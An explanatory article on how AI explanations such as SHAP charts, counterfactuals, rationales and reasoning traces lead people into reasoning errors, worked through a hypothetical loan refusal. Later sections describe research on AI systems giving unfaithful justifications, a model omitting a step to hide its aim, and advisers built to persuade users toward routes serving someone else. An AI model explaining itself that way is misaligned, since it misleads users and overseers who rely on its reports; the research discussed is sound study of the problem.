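# How AI explanations trigger cognitive biases and reasoning errors

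## What AI explanations are and how they can mislead

An AI explanation is information meant to tell a person why an AI system produced a particular output. A bank clerk may see a bar chart of the factors behind a credit score, a radiologist may see a coloured patch on an X-ray, and a chatbot user may see a paragraph of reasons under the answer. The field that develops such explanations, called explainable AI (XAI), took shape around 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to fund it. Explanations were needed because the most accurate models compute their outputs from so many interacting numbers that even their developers cannot follow the computation step by step.

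Researchers do not agree on what counts as an explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, complain that the field's basic terms have no settled meaning, and offer only provisional definitions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more usable definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller adds that people who ask such questions nearly always want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons to think a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. In practice, people use "explanation" for both, since readers usually cannot tell them apart.

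The sender of an explanation is usually an AI system together with its designers, and the receiver is the person who reads it. Errors can enter at several stages between the sender's aim and the receiver's action.

### One loan application, explained six ways

In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a model to predict the chance that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The average prediction across all applicants is 32%. One applicant has a good credit history, three dependents and a yearly income of €36,000. The model predicts a 20% chance of default for this person. The lender refuses everyone above 15%, so the applicant gets no loan.

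A *feature attribution* assigns each input, or "feature", a share of the credit for one prediction. Here the credit history contributes −10 percentage points, the three dependents −7 and the income +5:

32 − 10 − 7 + 5 = 20

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method that produces sums of this form. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's profit among its members. The calculation starts with no information about the applicant, so the prediction is the average, 32%, and then adds the features one at a time. Suppose the credit history lowers the prediction by 9 points if it comes before the dependents and by 11 if it comes after them, because the two features interact in this model. Averaging over all possible orders gives −10. The dependents lower the prediction by 6 points before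 the credit history and by 8 after it, which averages to −7. Income adds 5 in every order.

These numbers show the lender how the prediction got from the average to 20%, but it is easy to read more into them. The −7 is not the effect of having fewer dependents. Removing that feature from the otherwise complete application raises the prediction by 8 points, and entering "none" could change it by some other amount. The contributions also depend on what the method compares the applicant with. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a man is compared with a row of zeros. With the same model and the same man, gender contributes 0 if the data code "male" as 0, and −10 if they code it as 1. If the lender had compared the applicant with approved borrowers, whose average risk might be 11%, the contributions would have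 to add up to +9 instead of −12.

Miller's point about contrast applies here too, because the attribution explains why the prediction is 20% rather than 32%, while the applicant wants to know why they were refused rather than approved. Most of the chart shows why this person is safer than average, but a hurried reader could mistake the longest bar, credit history, for the cause of the refusal.

A *counterfactual explanation* comes closer to answering the applicant's question. It describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, if the income had been €40,000 and everything else the same, the predicted risk would have been 14% and the lender would have approved the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for automated decisions, partly because a company can provide it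 without disclosing how its model works. They look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, though there may be several such changes. The lender learns how far the application was from the approval threshold. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) applies the same method to approved loans to answer the question "How much was I accepted by?"

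A *rule* lists conditions that together suffice for an output. For example, any applicant with an income below €40,000 and three dependents or fewer is refused. From this rule, the lender knows that even a perfect credit history would not change the outcome for anyone in that group. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, rules can be read directly from a simple model such as a decision tree, while a complex model requires a second program to derive them.

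A *saliency map* is an image overlay that marks the regions said to have influenced a prediction. Suppose another model reads the income from a scanned payslip, and the overlay colours the box with the net pay. The lender can see that the overlay marks this box and not the employer's logo, but can't see which figure the model extracted or whether that figure raised the risk. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such heat maps as claims that some parts of the input matter more than others. Researchers can test the claim by erasing the marked part and checking whether the output changes.

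A *rationale* is a text that gives reasons for an AI system's answer. A language model asked about this refusal might write that the credit record is good but the income is modest for a household with three dependents. This reason is easy to understand but wrong, because the dependents lowered the predicted risk. Factors can also affect predictions in unexpected directions in real lending models. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional model called LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, on records from the lending platform LendingClub. In that model, a higher interest rate went with a higher predicted chance of full repayment.

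A *reasoning trace* is the text that a language model generates before its final answer. If the lender used a language model for the assessment, the model might go through the payslip in its trace, estimate what the household has left each month and arrive at 20%. The lender would see considerations that a short rationale leaves out, such as a passing mention of the applicant's neighbourhood. The trace would not show whether its words actually produced that number. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) described the available tests as ways to disprove a trace with counterexamples or to estimate how much of it was after-the-fact reasoning, and called evaluating such text an open problem.

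### Four distinctions

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a person. The sentence about the household with three dependents is plausible but unfaithful, while the −7 in the attribution is odd but may still be faithful.

A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because good-looking highlights go with correct answers. But none of the highlights would accurately describe the model. Better performance by users is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Neither is their approval, because people who could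 already tell how the model works would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires interfering with the model, for example by replacing its learned numbers with random ones. If a method still gives the same explanation afterwards, it explains nothing about the model, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. Few methods pass every test perfectly, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

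AlMarri and colleagues looked for this gap in loan predictions. They had three small open language models from 2024 estimate the chance of repayment, asked the models whether each feature helps or hurts an application, and compared the replies with SHAP values for 250 loans. The two often agreed. But all three models rated a high debt-to-income ratio as a negative factor, even though high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment in one of them, Gemma-2-9B. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the question about each feature came in a separate prompt that didn't refer to a particular loan, and the SHAP values were estimated from only four orderings of the features.

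The *feeling of understanding* differs from *tested understanding*. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) notes that an explanation can leave a false impression of understanding, or none at all, whatever its quality. The paper divides understanding into "knowing that" and "knowing how", each of which can be shallow or deep. A loan officer who can recite the three contributions has a shallow form of "knowing that", and may still be unable to advise the applicant. Asking the officer whether the explanation was clear measures the feeling of understanding. To test understanding, a researcher could give the officer a new application with its explanation and ask what the model will predict.

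*Trust* is an attitude towards a system, and *reliance* is acting on its output. A loan officer may trust a model and still recheck every refusal by hand, while an overworked colleague may distrust it and follow it anyway. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two studies from 2019 that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that they did so more often when given explanations. Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm and found that explanations had no effect. The two results need not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance rather than trust. According to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), most studies use self-reported trust, so they are weak evidence of what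 people will do.

A *local explanation*, such as the −7, covers one case, while a *global explanation* covers the whole model. A global explanation might rank the features by their average influence over all applicants, and dependents could come last if most applicants have none. In the LightGBM model of AlMarri and colleagues, LendingClub's own credit sub-grade came first, with more than twice the average influence of income. Drawing a global conclusion from a local explanation is risky even for very similar cases. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) plots SHAP values for a heart patient and the 50 most similar patients. In one plot, age raises the predicted risk for some of them and lowers it for others of nearly the same age.

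### Biases and honest errors

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm of reasoning. "Systematic" means that the errors lean in one direction, so they do not cancel out over many people. Without a stated norm, "biased" may mean only that someone disagreed with the researcher. One norm in the loan case is that the order in which the screen lists the three contributions should not affect the decision, because they add up to the same total in any order. If loan officers who see the credit history first approve more often than officers who see the income first, they show a primacy effect, which means they give too much weight to the first piece of information. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the biases that distort how people read explanations, along with a tendency to find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones.

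Users can also be misled without reasoning badly, when the explanation itself is wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that some versions of the Shapley method give credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose the lender's chart shows a contribution from the applicant's postcode, although the model has no access to postcodes. An officer who concludes that the address affected the score has reasoned correctly from a false premise. Warnings about bias would not help this officer, who needs a better explanation method. Bove and colleagues separate system failures from user failures, and recommend first checking whether explanations are faithful to the model, since developers can do that without recruiting participants.

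Some cases fit neither description well. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and learns that she would have received it with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that saving more than the target cannot reduce her chances, and that being 34 by then will not affect the decision. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false even though the explanation is true. Calling her biased would require a norm such as "infer only what the explanation guarantees", and nobody has told her what it guarantees. Her mistake concerns *explanatory scope*, the set of conclusions that an explanation justifies. Günther and colleagues want providers to state that scope, which seems fairer than expecting applicants to work it out.

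The people or systems giving an explanation can also claim more than it supports. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) presents an example dialogue in which a system lists the SHAP values behind a refused loan, then adds that a higher income would probably improve the income value and could help the overall evaluation. The SHAP values alone do not support that counterfactual claim.

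Most studies of these errors assume dual-process theory, which holds that people think in two ways, often called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, intuitive and relies on shortcuts, while System 2 is slow and effortful and can check the result. On this account, an officer who glances at the longest bar and decides has used System 1, and a good design would prompt System 2. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) applies this theory to a think-aloud study in which people anchored (stayed too close to the first information they received) when they used feature charts, but not when they used examples. It attributes this difference to the examples engaging the "rational cognitive system", but the finding does not depend on there being two systems. Psychologists dispute whether speed, lack of effort and proneness to error occur together, and fast judgement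 is often good. An experienced officer, for example, may recognise a forged payslip at a glance.

### Why people want explanations

People mostly ask for explanations to learn, and they ask most often when something has surprised them. Miller concludes from the psychological literature that they want a picture of the system that lets them predict what it will do next. Wachter and colleagues add two practical aims for people affected by a decision: grounds to contest it and advice on what to change before the next attempt. If an explanation is faithful, an applicant can learn from it that the model counted someone else's unpaid debt, and object.

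Lawmakers have partly addressed the second of these interests. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send notices about adverse decisions, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations in certain circumstances.

The lender, for its part, wants explanations so that it can catch errors. If a chart shows three dependents lowering an applicant's predicted risk, someone should check the data. Larger households in this region may really repay more reliably, or somebody may have coded the column backwards. The people who provide explanations do not always share this interest in catching errors. Miller observes that a provider who wants to win trust may prefer a convincing explanation to a more accurate one. In the loan case, the convincing explanation would be the sentence about a modest income and three dependents, and nobody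 who read it would check the column.

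## The stages of an explanation, from the sender's aim to the receiver's action

A loan officer may read an explanation and then make the wrong decision because the explanation left out the important fact, because the officer misread it, or because the officer understood it but was too busy to act. The decision alone does not show which of these happened, so researchers separate such cases by dividing the process into stages.

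El-Assady and Moruzzi (2022), in *Which Biases and Reasoning Pitfalls do Explanations Trigger?*, proposed a "communication dynamics model" for people and AI systems that solve problems together. The model separates the sender's intention and strategy from the effects that the receiver perceives, and they use it to examine how the sender's choices influence the receiver's perception. They also present potential biases and reasoning pitfalls, and six desiderata for explanations designed around people. The model is a proposal about where errors could arise and does not measure how often they do.

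Intention and strategy are worth separating because one intention allows several strategies. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) describes two strategies. A sender can state a claim and then justify it, or start from the evidence and build up to the claim. For example, a lender who wants loan officers to catch mistakes could put "refuse" at the top of the screen with the reasons below, or show the applicant's data first and the recommendation last. The content is the same either way, but officers who already know the recommendation may read the data differently.

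Besides the perceived effect, the lender needs to know what the officer who received the explanation concluded from it and did next.

### Signal, meaning and effect

The terms "sender" and "receiver" come from engineering. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948) follows a message from a source through a transmitter, a channel and a receiver to its destination. Shannon asked how much uncertainty about the original message remains once the signal has arrived, and called this quantity the equivocation:

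H(X | Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x | y)

Here X is what the sender transmitted and Y is what arrived. Suppose the lender's chart uses red bars for features that raised the risk and green bars for features that lowered it, and an officer prints it in black and white. The printout shows the length of the income bar but not whether income raised or lowered the risk. If the officer considers both equally likely, p(x | y) is ½ for each and the equivocation is one bit, compared with zero on a colour screen.

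Even with zero equivocation, the officer may not understand the chart. Shannon's theory assumes that both ends share a fixed code, but people interpret messages using knowledge that the other side cannot inspect. Warren Weaver therefore distinguished three problems in a chapter published with Shannon's theory in 1949. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols arrive, the semantic problem is how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is whether that meaning affects behaviour as intended.

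*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) gives an example of a message that was received but misunderstood. On a foggy runway in Tenerife in 1977, a captain radioed that his aircraft was "at takeoff", meaning that it had started its takeoff run. The controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died.

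The officer can misread the −7 for the three dependents in the same way, though with smaller consequences. The screen can show the number correctly while the officer takes it for the effect of having fewer dependents. Weaver's three problems also call for different tests. A researcher could ask the officer to repeat the number, then to say what follows from it, and then to decide on the application. An officer who does well on one test may still do poorly on the next.

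### Explanation as conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation helps explain why a careful reader would draw more from a chart than it supports. Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. Listeners assume that a speaker tells the truth (the maxim of quality), sticks to the point (relation), speaks clearly (manner) and gives enough information (quantity). These assumptions let them work out what the speaker means but does not say. If someone answers an invitation with "I've got a class at noon", the listener takes it as a refusal, because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant.

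The psychologist Denis Hilton applied this idea to explanations in 1990. He distinguished a diagnosis stage, in which the explainer works out the cause, from a presentation stage, in which the explainer conveys it to someone. Miller explains that presentation is a conversation and follows the rules of conversation. One rule is that explainers should leave out causes they think the listener already knows.

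Suppose the officer asks a colleague why the lender refused an applicant, and the colleague says "the income". The officer will assume that the colleague mentioned income because it matters, and that the colleague left out nothing equally important. Both assumptions are reasonable when the colleague is cooperative.

An attribution chart does not meet the reader's expectations that an explanation will be relevant and give enough information. SHAP calculates a contribution for every feature in the model, whether or not the feature is relevant to the officer's question, and the designers then cut the list to fit the screen. An officer who expects relevance will read each bar as a reason for the refusal, even though two of the three bars show features that lowered the risk. An officer who expects enough information will assume that the chart covers everything important, though it cannot show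 a document that nobody entered into the system.

Some evidence suggests that people bring these expectations to machines. Bove and colleagues cite 2017 work showing that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, and so expect them to explain themselves in the terms people use. It is less clear how far this applies to a plain bar chart. If it does, designers can choose the content to fit the question, or tell the reader how they chose it, for example with the label "the 3 largest of 40 contributions".

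An explanation's presentation can also mislead readers when its content is correct. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) cites an experiment with heat maps over text in which the method had identified the right information, but the length of a word distorted what readers took from the colours.

Hilton's two stages are hard to separate, because the explainer has to know the listener's question before choosing a cause. Income was the answer to the loan applicant's question, but the longest bar in the chart was credit history. *A communication-first account of explanation* takes this further by basing a formal theory of causal explanation on a theory of conversation. In that theory, explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The qualities that philosophers usually admire in explanations then follow from the rules of communication.

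### Three other ways to divide the failures

Bove and colleagues sort failures by which part of the explanation process caused them. In their account, a successful explanation needs an accurate model, a method that explains the model faithfully and meets the user's needs, and a user who understands the result and uses it properly. On the system side, they list misleading explanations, where the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, and contradictory ones. An explanation can contradict itself, the explanation of a similar case, or another method's explanation of the same case.

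The failures listed on the user side are explanations in a form that does not fit the user's needs, explanations that conflict with an expert's knowledge, and biased inferences. The example of a poor fit comes from a 2019 design workshop for a diagnosis tool, where many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the feature scores they were getting. Calling this a user failure seems odd, since the designers chose the format.

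Some failures are the fault of neither the sender nor the receiver. Two similar applicants may receive very different explanations because the model's behaviour changes abruptly between them. This can confuse the officer even when the explanations are faithful and the officer's idea of "similar" is sensible. Bove and colleagues note with some surprise that researchers have responded by training new models whose explanations are more stable, although the explanations were meant to describe the original model.

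*How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues, 2022) reviews 37 papers from a collection of 285 and identifies four relations between biases and explanations: biases affect how people design explanation methods, biases distort the user studies that evaluate those methods, explanations reduce some biases, and explanations make others worse. This scheme is valuable because it counts designers and researchers among the people who can be biased, but it does not show at which point in reading an explanation a bias takes effect. The 37 papers also cannot show how common the biases are, because the reviewers selected papers that reveal them.

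Abbaschian starts from misunderstanding in general and covers conversations between people as well as exchanges with AI agents. A misunderstanding, on this account, is a difference between the meaning M that a speaker wanted to convey and the meaning M̂ that the listener reconstructed, provided that the difference is large enough to matter:

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

Here d measures how far apart the two meanings are, and τ is the point at which the difference would change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. If an officer reads a predicted risk of 20% as 21%, the decision does not change, because the lender refuses both. Reading 14% as 16% would change the decision, because the threshold is 15%.

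Abbaschian then writes communication as a chain of conditional probabilities. In shortened form, the chain is:

p(X | M, K_S) · p(Y | X) · p(M̂ | Y, K_L)

The speaker puts the meaning M into an expression X, guided by K_S, the speaker's beliefs about what the listener knows. The medium turns X into Y, which reaches the listener. The listener reconstructs M̂ from Y using K_L, the listener's own knowledge and assumptions. An error in one term carries through to everything after it, even if the later steps work properly. A correct conclusion is evidence that the earlier steps went well, but not proof, because two errors can cancel out.

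Abbaschian draws on nine fields of research to identify eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding, which operate at eight points in this chain. Eight of the mechanisms mainly create a misunderstanding, and two mainly make an existing one worse. The remaining mechanism is a failure of repair. Repair is the everyday checking and correcting that brings misunderstandings to light. People in conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, but they do so less readily when they know they are talking to a machine.

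AI agents can interfere at different points. An agent that summarises a message removes cues the reader may need, while an agent that writes for someone chooses the wording based on assumptions that person never sees. If an agent passes messages between two others, nobody in the chain may be able to notice an earlier mistake. At a lender, one agent might summarise the application and another write the refusal letter. Abbaschian derives these risks from research on people rather than from tests of working agents. The classification also needs testing, because one author coded all nine example cases, six of which were constructed or stylised.

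The definition also leaves a gap for AI explanations. An officer who reads a fluent but false rationale exactly as written has reconstructed its meaning correctly, so the definition does not count this as a misunderstanding. A SHAP chart comes from a calculation, so it may have no speaker's meaning to compare with the officer's reading. The chart's explanatory scope is a better standard for judging the officer's inference. The false rationale needs a separate category, which Bove and colleagues call misleading explanations.

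### One refusal that goes wrong at five stages

Combining these accounts gives five stages. *Aim and selection* covers what the explanation is for and what goes into it, including any unfaithful content. *Visual or verbal form* covers the chart, the wording and the medium. *Inference* is what the receiver concludes, and *action* is what the receiver does. The *reply* is the receiver's question, correction or new request, which starts the next round. The table compares these stages with two of the existing schemes.

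| Stage | Bove and colleagues | Abbaschian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim and selection | Misleading or contradictory content; content that does not answer the user's question | Forming the meaning; estimating what the other person knows |
| Visual or verbal form | Format that does not suit the user | Wording; limits of the medium |
| Inference | Conflict with prior knowledge; biased inferences | Settling what words refer to and presuppose; interpreting meaning and motive |
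| Action | No separate category | No separate category, but a change in action can make a difference matter |
| Reply | No separate category | Detection and repair |

Suppose the applicant in the loan example has had a pay rise. A letter from the employer gives the new income as €40,000, but the lender's database still contains the old figure of €36,000. With the correct figure, the model would predict a 14% risk and the lender would approve the loan. The officer can confirm the refusal, which would be wrong, or reopen the file.

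The first officer sees a screen with only the two largest contributions, −10 for the credit history and −7 for the dependents. The designers wanted a tidy display, and both numbers are faithful to the model. But the screen omits income, the only feature that raised the risk. The officer therefore has no reason to compare income with the letter and confirms the refusal.

At another branch the display includes all three features, but the officer works from a black-and-white printout. The income bar is the shortest and has lost its colour, so the officer takes it for a small point in the applicant's favour and doesn't look at the letter either.

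A third officer has the colour version, sees that income raised the risk by 5 points, and finds the letter. The pay rise is about 11% of the old income, so the officer assumes it would remove about 11% of those 5 points, leaving the risk at roughly 19.4%. This is an error of inference, because income's contribution to a prediction doesn't show how much the prediction would change if income changed. In this model, the new income would lower the prediction by 6 points, more than income's entire 5-point contribution.

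The fourth officer avoids that mistake and correctly concludes that someone should run the application again. But reopening a file takes twenty minutes, thirty other files are waiting, and the lender rewards officers for the number they close, so the officer confirms the refusal. A better explanation would not have helped, because the officer had already understood this one.

The fifth officer asks the lender's chat assistant, "Is the income correct?", meaning "Does it match the letter?" The assistant has access only to the database, so it compares the €36,000 the model used with the €36,000 on record and answers yes. Reassured, the officer confirms the refusal. Abbaschian points out that the repair of a misunderstanding goes through the same stages as the original message and is open to the same mistakes.

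The officers all made the same decision, but each needs a different remedy. The first needs a display that always includes the features that raised the risk, and the second needs plus and minus signs that are still visible when printed. For the third, the lender could show the prediction at €40,000. The fourth needs more time or a different incentive, and the fifth needs an assistant that can read the letter, or at least one that states what it compared.

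Several of these errors can affect the same decision. If the lender adds plus and minus signs to the printout, the second officer may notice the income but then make the same mistaken calculation as the third officer and still confirm the refusal. The signs would have corrected the first error, but a manager who looked only at the decisions would conclude that they made no difference.

### How experiments locate an error

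To find out where an error enters, experimenters change one stage and keep the others the same. Abbaschian describes one such experiment from psychology, which Keysar and colleagues published in 2000. A "director" asks a participant to move the tape, meaning a cassette that both can see. Another slot holds a roll of adhesive tape that only the participant can see.

Participants looked at the hidden slot longer when it held the adhesive tape than when it held an unrelated object, and many reached for the tape. Only the hidden object changed between the two conditions, so poor hearing or general carelessness would not explain the difference. The participants' error was to interpret the instruction from their own viewpoint, even though they could see which slots were hidden from the director.

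A lender could test its printout in a similar way. Imagine that 200 officers receive the same three contributions, half of them in colour and half in black and white. The researcher asks each officer whether income raised or lowered the risk, and then records whether the officer reopens the file. The results might look like this:

| Version | Officers | Gave the right direction | Reopened the file |
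| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Black and white | 100 | 40 | 30 |

If only officers who gave the right direction reopened the file, three quarters of them did so in each group (60 of 80, and 30 of 40). This suggests that the printout makes the direction harder to read but does not change what officers do once they know it. The quarter who gave the right direction but did not reopen the file point to a separate problem at a later stage.

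This comparison could mislead, because officers who read the direction correctly from a black-and-white printout may be unusually careful, and careful people may reopen more files anyway. So the researcher should also tell a random half of each group that income raised the risk. If the officers who are told reopen equally many files with either version, the difference between the versions came from reading the direction. Asking the question can also change behaviour by drawing attention to the income, so some officers should make the decision without being asked.

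The same approach works for the other stages. To test selection, the researcher keeps the chart style and removes the income bar for half of the officers. To test inference, the researcher shows all the officers the full chart, shows half of them the prediction at €40,000 as well, and asks everyone to estimate the new risk before deciding. To test action, the researcher keeps the explanation the same and varies how long it takes to reopen a file.

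Many studies compare people who receive an explanation with people who receive none. This comparison shows whether the explanation has an overall effect, but not at which stage an error begins, because the explanation adds new content, a visual form and more to read together. Studies that vary the quality of the content come closer to locating the error. *Don't Be Fooled* reports an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations from an AI decision aid had a "misinformation effect" on its users. An effect like this begins with selection, because the content itself is wrong, so clearer charts or more attentive readers would not correct it.

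### The objection that people build explanations together

Some linguists, psychologists and computer scientists reject the idea, implied by the five stages, that the sender decides what needs explaining and then transmits it. They think both parties construct the explanation as they talk. The explainer keeps checking what the listener understands, which they call monitoring, and adjusts the help accordingly, which they call scaffolding. The two even discover and agree on the gap in the listener's knowledge this way.

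Many real exchanges work this way. An officer might ask why the risk is 20%, notice from the answer that the income record looks out of date, and then ask how to correct it. The sender could not have selected the right content in advance, because the officer did not yet have that question.

If the objection is right, the stage model no longer has a fixed standard for a correct inference, because the subject of the explanation changes along the way. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The fifth officer's vague question contributed to the assistant's misleading "yes", so the sender was only partly at fault.

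The transmission model still works within a single turn. In each reply, one party chooses content and puts it into words, and the other interprets it and responds. That is enough to find the mistake in the assistant's answer. The model also fits a printed chart or a refusal letter, which the receiver cannot question. El-Assady and Moruzzi include interactions between sender and receiver as well as explanations, so they do not treat communication as purely one-way.

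*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) tested how much joint construction takes place when the explainer is an AI system, using Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. Participants spent up to 15 minutes learning about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle. For some of them, the model was told only to act as an explainer. For others, its instructions defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both. The analysis covered 277 people.

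With the longer instructions, the model more often tested participants' prior knowledge and asked questions to check their understanding. Participants sent 9.3 messages on average, compared with 8.2 in the other group, and stayed about a minute longer. But the model still tended towards monologues and adjusted its explanations inconsistently. Fichtel and colleagues report that the approach seemed to improve understanding only in selected cases. The findings come from a single older model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models adapt.

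The experiment also shows why dialogue is difficult to study stage by stage. The longer instructions changed both the model's questions and the length of its replies, so researchers cannot tell from the comparison which change made people more active. They also cannot keep the content fixed, because participants' questions change it. They can get around this by recording each conversation and showing it to a second person, who receives the same information but cannot ask questions. If the first person understands more, the advantage comes from taking part, or from getting answers that fit their own questions, rather than from the information alone.

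## What the sender intends, selects and leaves out

The first of the five officers saw two true contributions but not the income. Other explanations are unintentionally false, like the rationale that attributed the decision to the three dependents. A sender can also choose an explanation for its effect. A lender that wants fewer complaints could show applicants only the reasons they are least likely to dispute.

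Selective explanations, unfaithful explanations and explanations designed to persuade can look identical to the receiver, but they need different fixes. An honest designer can restore an omitted factor, such as income, and a better method can replace one that produces unfaithful explanations, but a sender who profits from the receiver's error has no reason to correct it.

### Intent and the grey area

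Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, sorts misleading explanations by whether anyone meant to mislead. Unintentional deception comes from the limits of an explanation method or from human factors. Intentional deception works through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. In the loan case, a lender could fabricate a reason that the model never used, conceal the contribution of the postcode, or manipulate the chart's scale so that one bar looks much larger than the others. "Unintentional deception" is an awkward phrase because deception normally implies intent. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability pitfalls*, call harmful effects that nobody planned "pitfalls".

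The more useful part of Tekkesinoglu's scheme is a grey area between the two, where people know a method's weaknesses and ignore or exploit them. Suppose the lender's developers learn that their version of SHAP assigns importance to features the model doesn't use, and keep it because the charts look reassuring. This is no longer an honest mistake, even though they haven't made anything up.

The grey area is large because the same decision can often be explained in several ways, which Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou call the disagreement problem in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. A lender could run five explanation methods on each loan refusal and publish whichever chart leaves out the postcode. An auditor who sees only that chart cannot tell whether the lender chose the method in good faith, which is why Tekkesinoglu doubts that explanations can help much in holding companies to account.

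Knowing the sender's intent also does little to identify what is wrong with the content. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides faulty justifications by language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", such as a valid-looking argument with a hidden gap. Each can occur with or without a strategic goal. A model may skip a step because its training favoured short answers, or because the step would reveal what it was trying to do. Existing benchmarks overwhelmingly test for fabrication, so there is much less evidence about omissions like the missing income bar.

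Some definitions of lying would cover almost every AI explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) raises the possibility that any after-the-fact reconstruction is a form of lying, because the system never used it to decide, and that a minimal explanation lies by omission if it relies on the listener's false beliefs. The book then reserves the word "lie" for information that the agent knows to be false. This narrower definition seems better, since the broad one would count nearly everyone who gives a short answer as a liar.

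### Persuading people with true statements

A sender can persuade without making false statements. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, built route advisers that served someone else's interest, such as that of a shop owner who pays for traffic to pass the shop. Fifty participants saw maps with several routes between two points, each marked only with its travel time. They chose a route, received a recommendation, typically for a longer one, and chose again.

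The researchers based the advisers on findings, many from Miller's survey, about what people like in explanations. One adviser gave a long, accurate description of traffic signals, topography and distance, but no reason for preferring its route. Another compared its route only with slower ones.

| Adviser | Method | Recommendations that changed the choice | Participants who would install it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
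| Exhaustive | Long, true and uninformative text | Over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | Comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's taste | 18% | 4% |

Masters and colleagues report that 88% of participants changed their minds, but that figure counts everyone who switched at least once in the whole experiment. The rates for each recommendation are more informative, and they show that people did not accept just any text. Flattery and formulas did fairly badly, while a partial comparison, the kind of explanation people normally want, did well.

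For comparison, another adviser also recommended the wrong route but presented the options in a plain table ranked by speed. It changed people's choices 10.7% of the time. Much of the other advisers' influence therefore probably came from their explanations, though the table not only removed the persuasive text but also made the fastest route easy to see.

### Why plausibility is a poor target

Developers can reward persuasion without intending to. A common measure of an explanation method, called plausibility, is how closely its output matches the reason a person would have given, for example how much a heat map overlaps with the region a doctor marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of work from 2014 to 2020 in which 181 papers evaluated a new method quantitatively. Of those, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

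The central problem is that a more convincing explanation method also makes more of the model's mistakes convincing. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and an explanation method makes half of its outputs look convincing, whether they are right or wrong. Ten wrong predictions then come with convincing explanations. If the developers switch to a method that convinces people in 80% of cases, the number rises to 16, but the model is no more accurate. The paper calls a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. It discusses six reasons people give for using plausibility anyway.

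Plausible explanations are often easier to understand, but people can also understand an implausible one. If a system labels a picture "bee" and highlights a flower, the heat map alone is puzzling. Adding the words "the model looked at the flower" makes the reasoning clear, even though a flower is a bad reason for seeing a bee. The case for separating plausibility from ease of understanding is strongest when plausibility is measured by computed overlap scores. When people rate plausibility themselves, clearer text may well raise the rating.

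Transparency depends on how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and a high plausibility score for a given explanation provides no information about that. This weakens another reason for seeking plausible explanations, which is that they make a model more transparent.

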